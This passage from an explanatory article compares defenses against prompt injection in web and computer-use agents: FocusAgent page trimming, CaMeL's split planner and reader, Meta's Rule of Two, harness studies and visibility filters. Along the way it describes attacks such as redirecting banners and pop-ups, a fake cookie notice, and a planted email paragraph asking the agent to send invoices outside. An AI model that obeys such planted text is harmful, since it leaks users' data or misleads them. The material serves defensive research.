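An agent can also avoid reading most of a page. *FocusAgent* (Kerboua, Omidi Shayegan and colleagues, 2025) puts a small language model in front of a web agent. At each step, the small model receives the user's goal and the page's accessibility tree with numbered lines, and returns the ranges of lines that the next step may need. A program deletes the rest, leaves a note of how many lines it removed, and passes the result to the main model. The small model has instructions to keep a line when in doubt, which worked better than stricter trimming.

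Without attacks, trimming removed half or more of the page and only slightly reduced the agent's success rate. On WorkArena, a set of office tasks, the GPT-4.1 agent completed 53.2% of tasks with its better trimming model and 53.6% with full pages, and trimming made the whole run 31% cheaper. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost four to five percentage points, mostly because the trimmed page sometimes omitted information it needed.

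For the security tests, the researchers added a warning about attacks to the main model's prompt. They used 114 tasks on a copy of Reddit and three attacks. Two attacks told the agent to visit another address, one through a banner and the other through a pop-up. The third used a banner to replace the user's goal with a similar one. The table gives results for GPT-4.1 in percent, with the attack success rate first and the share of user tasks completed second.

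| Defense | No attack (tasks only) | Banner | Pop-up | Similar goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.8 | 32.4 / 34.8 | 90.4 / 0 | 66.4 / 5.3 |
| Warning only | 50.9 | 32.1 / 39.2 | 73.4 / 0.8 | 44.7 / 33.6 |
| Detector that stops the agent | 46.5 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Warning and trimming | 51.8 | 0.9 / 42.1 | 1.0 / 2.0 | 0.9 / 47.4 |

Trimming stopped nearly all the attacks and, for the two banner attacks, let the agent finish most of the tasks it could do without an attack. The detector was just as safe but ended every attacked task. With trimming, pop-ups still blocked the agent. The small model removed the pop-up from the page description, including its close button, because the button's text contained the injection. The main model therefore had no information about the pop-up and couldn't close it.

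With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the warning alone stopped every banner and pop-up attack. The agent completed 20.2% of tasks despite the pop-ups when it had only the warning, compared with 1.8% when trimming was added. Trimming is most useful for models that ignore warnings.

These attacks were also easier to trim than many real ones. A request to visit an unrelated address has nothing to do with the user's goal, and even the similar goals competed with a goal the small model already had. Kerboua and colleagues did not test attacks written to make the small model keep a line. In an email like EchoLeak's, the injection is part of a text on the subject the user is asking about, and if the user wants a summary, every line is relevant.

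### Fixing the plan before reading anything untrusted

A stricter defense prevents untrusted text from reaching the model that chooses the agent's actions. In 2023 Willison proposed using two models, one that plans and acts but never sees untrusted content, and another that reads the content but can't use tools. The first model sets the agent's steps, so planted text can't add one, but the text can still change the information those steps use, such as the address an email is sent to. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains how CaMeL, a system published in 2025, deals with this by also tracking where each piece of information came from.

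Suppose a user asks an assistant to find the delivery date in a supplier's latest email and send it to a colleague, Dana. The email gives the date, but it also contains a paragraph in normal black type that asks the reader to send last month's invoices to an outside address for an audit. If a single model reads the email and can send messages, it might do so. CaMeL would handle the request in four steps:

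1. The planning model receives only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the supplier's latest email, extracts the delivery date and sends it to Dana.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and tags it with its origin.
3. The reading model extracts the date. If the planted paragraph influences this model, it may return a false date or some other text, but it can't open the invoices or add a recipient. The interpreter stores the result with a tag showing that it came from the email.
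4. Before sending anything, the interpreter runs a policy, a small program that checks the tags. Dana's address came from the user's request, so the policy can allow the message.

The invoices stay where they are, because no step in the plan opens them. If the user had asked the assistant to send the invoices to the address in the email, the plan would include that step, and only the policy could stop it. A policy could block sending private files to any address that came from an outside message. But someone has to write such rules, and a strict one would also block a genuine request from an auditor.

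CaMeL works badly when the user doesn't know the steps in advance. If the user asks the assistant to do whatever an email requires, the planner can't write a useful program without reading the email. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) describe this as a fundamental limitation of both CaMeL and Fides, a similar system that plans one action at a time without showing the planner what the tools return.

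Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that control a computer through its screen. This is harder because the planner can't know in advance whether a cookie notice will appear or where a button will be. Their planner writes a program with branches for likely situations, and a separate model looks at the screen to choose which branch to follow. The average plan had 213 lines of code and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks with simpler tools. On OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, the system kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models, although some small open models improved by up to 19%.

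The researchers also found that an attacker can mislead the agent without adding a new instruction, by putting a fake cookie notice in an advertisement. The plan already includes a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicks the advertisement and lands on the attacker's site. The notice is visible, so a visibility filter would keep it. CaMeL's policies don't help much either, because the effect of a click depends on what is under the pointer. The researchers tested two further checks, one that compares the screen with the page's code and one that asks another model, and designed attacks that exploit the weaknesses of each.

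### Limiting what one agent can combine

Developers can apply Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) to existing kinds of agents. It lists three properties: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and being able to change something or communicate with the outside. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, Meta advises giving an agent no more than two of these in one session. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, such as human approval.

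The assistant that reads the supplier's email has all three properties if it can also open the user's other files and send messages freely. The developer could restrict any of the three properties, and the choice would affect what the planted paragraph could do.

| Restriction | How the assistant handles the supplier's email | What the planted paragraph can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs | Reads it only if the supplier is a trusted sender | Reach the assistant if someone takes over the supplier's account |
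| Private data | Sees this email but no invoices or other private files | Make the assistant send unwanted messages |
| Outside communication | Sends only to trusted recipients such as Dana, or after a person approves the draft | Give Dana a false date, or persuade the person to approve |

In this case, restricting outgoing messages looks best. The assistant can still do what the user asked, but it can't send the invoices out without approval. Approval is a weak last defense, as the experiment by Hossain and colleagues showed, whereas a fixed list of recipients doesn't depend on anyone's attention.

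A developer also has to recognize everything that counts as outside communication. In the EchoLeak attack, for example, the data left through an image request. For this reason, one of Meta's own examples, a travel assistant, may not open web addresses it has constructed itself. Permission to use a service is too broad by itself. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions an agent is authorized to take.

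The rule came with hypothetical examples but no test results. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison called it the best practical advice available while there is no reliable defense against prompt injection. He later objected to treating an agent as safe when it takes untrustworthy inputs and can change things, because it can do harm without access to private data. The Cline incident supports his objection, since the issue-sorting agent had few permissions and still gave strangers a way into the release process.

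Meta's defense applies to a single session and assumes that a new session starts with an empty context, but an assistant with long-term memory can carry planted text from one session into the next.

### How much the surrounding software matters

CaMeL and the Rule of Two change the harness, the software around the model. The harness interprets the user's goal, captures the page, organizes the planning and carries out the actions. *Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the harness affects security by running each of six open-source harness setups with seven models.

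They built 505 attack tasks of three kinds: harmful requests from the user, instructions planted in web pages, and deceptive page designs, such as a form that asks for a credit card number it doesn't need. Each task had a harmless counterpart that required the same clicks or typing. They excluded results where an agent failed at both, so that an agent didn't appear secure just because it couldn't use the page. The table gives the lowest and highest attack success rates, averaged over the models for each harness and over the harnesses for each model.

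| Attack | Range across harnesses | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions | 8% to 49% | 28% to 38% |
| Deceptive page design | 23% to 54% | 23% to 47% |
| Harmful requests from the user | 8% to 43% | 3% to 58% |

For planted instructions, the choice of harness mattered far more than the choice of model. The model mattered more for harmful requests from users, which developers train models to refuse. Claude Opus 4.5 carried out 3% of those requests but followed planted instructions 36% of the time. The ranges depend on which harnesses and models the researchers chose. They also tested two commercial agents separately, which followed planted instructions 14% and 17% of the time. None of the models dates from 2026, except possibly those in the commercial agents.

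The researchers then changed one part of a harness at a time, reran 100 attacks from web pages with GPT-4o, and measured what share of the attacks that reached each stage were stopped there. One harness, Agent-E, extracts only relevant text and elements from a page. When it passed on everything, the share stopped at the reading stage fell from 56.9% to 50.7%, a difference that could be chance in a sample of this size. Reminding the planner of the user's goal had a larger effect. Removing this reminder from Skyvern 1.0 cut the share stopped at the planning stage from 70.7% to 54.1%, while showing Agent-E's planner the user's original request raised it from 19.4% to 43.6%. Before this change, Agent-E's planner had received only another model's summary, in which planted instructions could look like part of the plan.

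When the researchers left out the injected instruction, the harness SeeAct still took the unsafe action in 50.0% of the remaining tasks, compared with 49.4% when the instruction was there. In one example, a course selection form included a field for a credit card number, and the agent filled it in. Filters and detectors can't find an injection in such a page because there isn't one, but a check on whether the action serves the user's request could still stop the unsafe action.

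### Answers that planted text can still skew

These limits on actions do little to stop attacks that only change the model's answer. When a user asks for a summary, a comparison or a recommendation, planted text can alter it without triggering any forbidden action.

Suppose a user asks the assistant which of three suppliers to choose, and one supplier's page contains a visible paragraph written to make a model prefer it. Under CaMeL, the planner writes a program that reads the three pages, asks the reading model for a choice and shows the result to the user. If the reading model recommends the wrong supplier, the program has still run as planned, and the policy gives no reason to block the answer. The Rule of Two doesn't prevent this either, and Meta lists misinformation in an agent's response among the less serious results of injection that the rule doesn't cover.

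Such attacks are common and often easier than making an agent act. Khodayari and colleagues found far more requests for favorable treatment than injected commands in their web count, and the revised injections tested by Chen and colleagues altered answers more often than they caused actions. These attacks can also cause the same harm more slowly, since a user who believes a false recommendation may send the payment personally.

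A fixed plan can at least limit a malicious page's influence. The program could have the reading model extract the price and delivery time from each supplier's page separately, then compare the numbers with ordinary code. One supplier's page then couldn't influence how the model reads the others, although it could still list a false price. This doesn't work for questions of judgment, such as which review is most convincing. The origin tags could help there if the assistant showed the user that its recommendation was based mainly on the supplier's own page. An independent source helps too, as the genuine DeBank site did in Zscaler's test.

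### What these defenses cost in usefulness

The main objection to these defenses is that they make agents less useful. People want an agent because it can read something unexpected and decide what to do next, and CaMeL removes much of that ability. Keeping at most 57% of a frontier model's performance is a serious limitation for a general computer assistant. A person who has to approve every message also saves less time, and Meta acknowledges that some popular uses, such as agents that run in the background, fit the Rule of Two poorly.

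But attacks also make an undefended agent less useful. In the FocusAgent tests with banners present, the GPT-4.1 agent completed 34.8% of its tasks without a defense and 42.1% with trimming and a warning. Benchmarks can also exaggerate how much a defense reduces an agent's usefulness. *Indirect Prompt Injections* points out that some injections in AgentDojo replace information the agent needs, such as the contents of a bill it is supposed to pay. No defense would let the agent complete such a task, so a low score on AgentDojo is partly due to the benchmark's design.

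The loss in performance may also shrink over time. Foerster and colleagues found that their system solved substantially more tasks with stronger planning models and several attempts at a plan. However, they count a task as solved if at least one attempt succeeds, and in ordinary use someone would have to identify the attempt that worked.

Developers don't have to restrict every task equally. An agent that sends a known colleague a date from an email needs little freedom, so following a fixed plan barely reduces its usefulness. An agent doing open-ended research needs much more freedom, and a developer can give it a browser without access to the user's accounts or files. Meta also allows an agent to change its permissions during a session, for example by browsing the web first and then losing all outside communication before it opens internal systems. The objection that restrictions make agents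 less useful is strongest for an agent that must read strangers' messages, decide what they require and act on private accounts without supervision. Developers would be restricting that agent to avoid a risk that nobody yet knows how to remove.

### A visibility filter as an extra layer

A visibility filter can run before any of these defenses, as soon as the agent fetches a page or an email. Tools like those of Li and of Guo and Wei add only milliseconds. Text that passes the filter must keep its untrusted tag, because the filter checks only whether a person could see it. An agent that reads filtered email still counts as processing untrustworthy inputs under the Rule of Two.

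The filter is most useful against attacks that the other defenses don't stop. CaMeL doesn't stop a hidden sentence from influencing a recommendation, but a filter that deletes the sentence does. The filter might also help with the pop-ups that blocked FocusAgent. If the injection is in a hidden label on the close button, the filter could delete the label and leave the button, which is close to what Kerboua and colleagues suggest for future work.

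How much a hidden-text filter adds depends on which attacks the second defense misses. Suppose that 62 of 100 injections are hidden and 38 visible, as in Unit 42's count, and that the second defense misses 5% of the hidden ones and 20% of the visible ones. These rates are invented, but the BrowseSafe results also show a higher miss rate for visible injections. The second defense alone would let through about 10.7 injections. Filtering out 90% of the hidden ones first would reduce this to about 7.9, a cut of 26%. If the second defense missed hidden and visible injections equally often, the same filter would cut the number by 56%.
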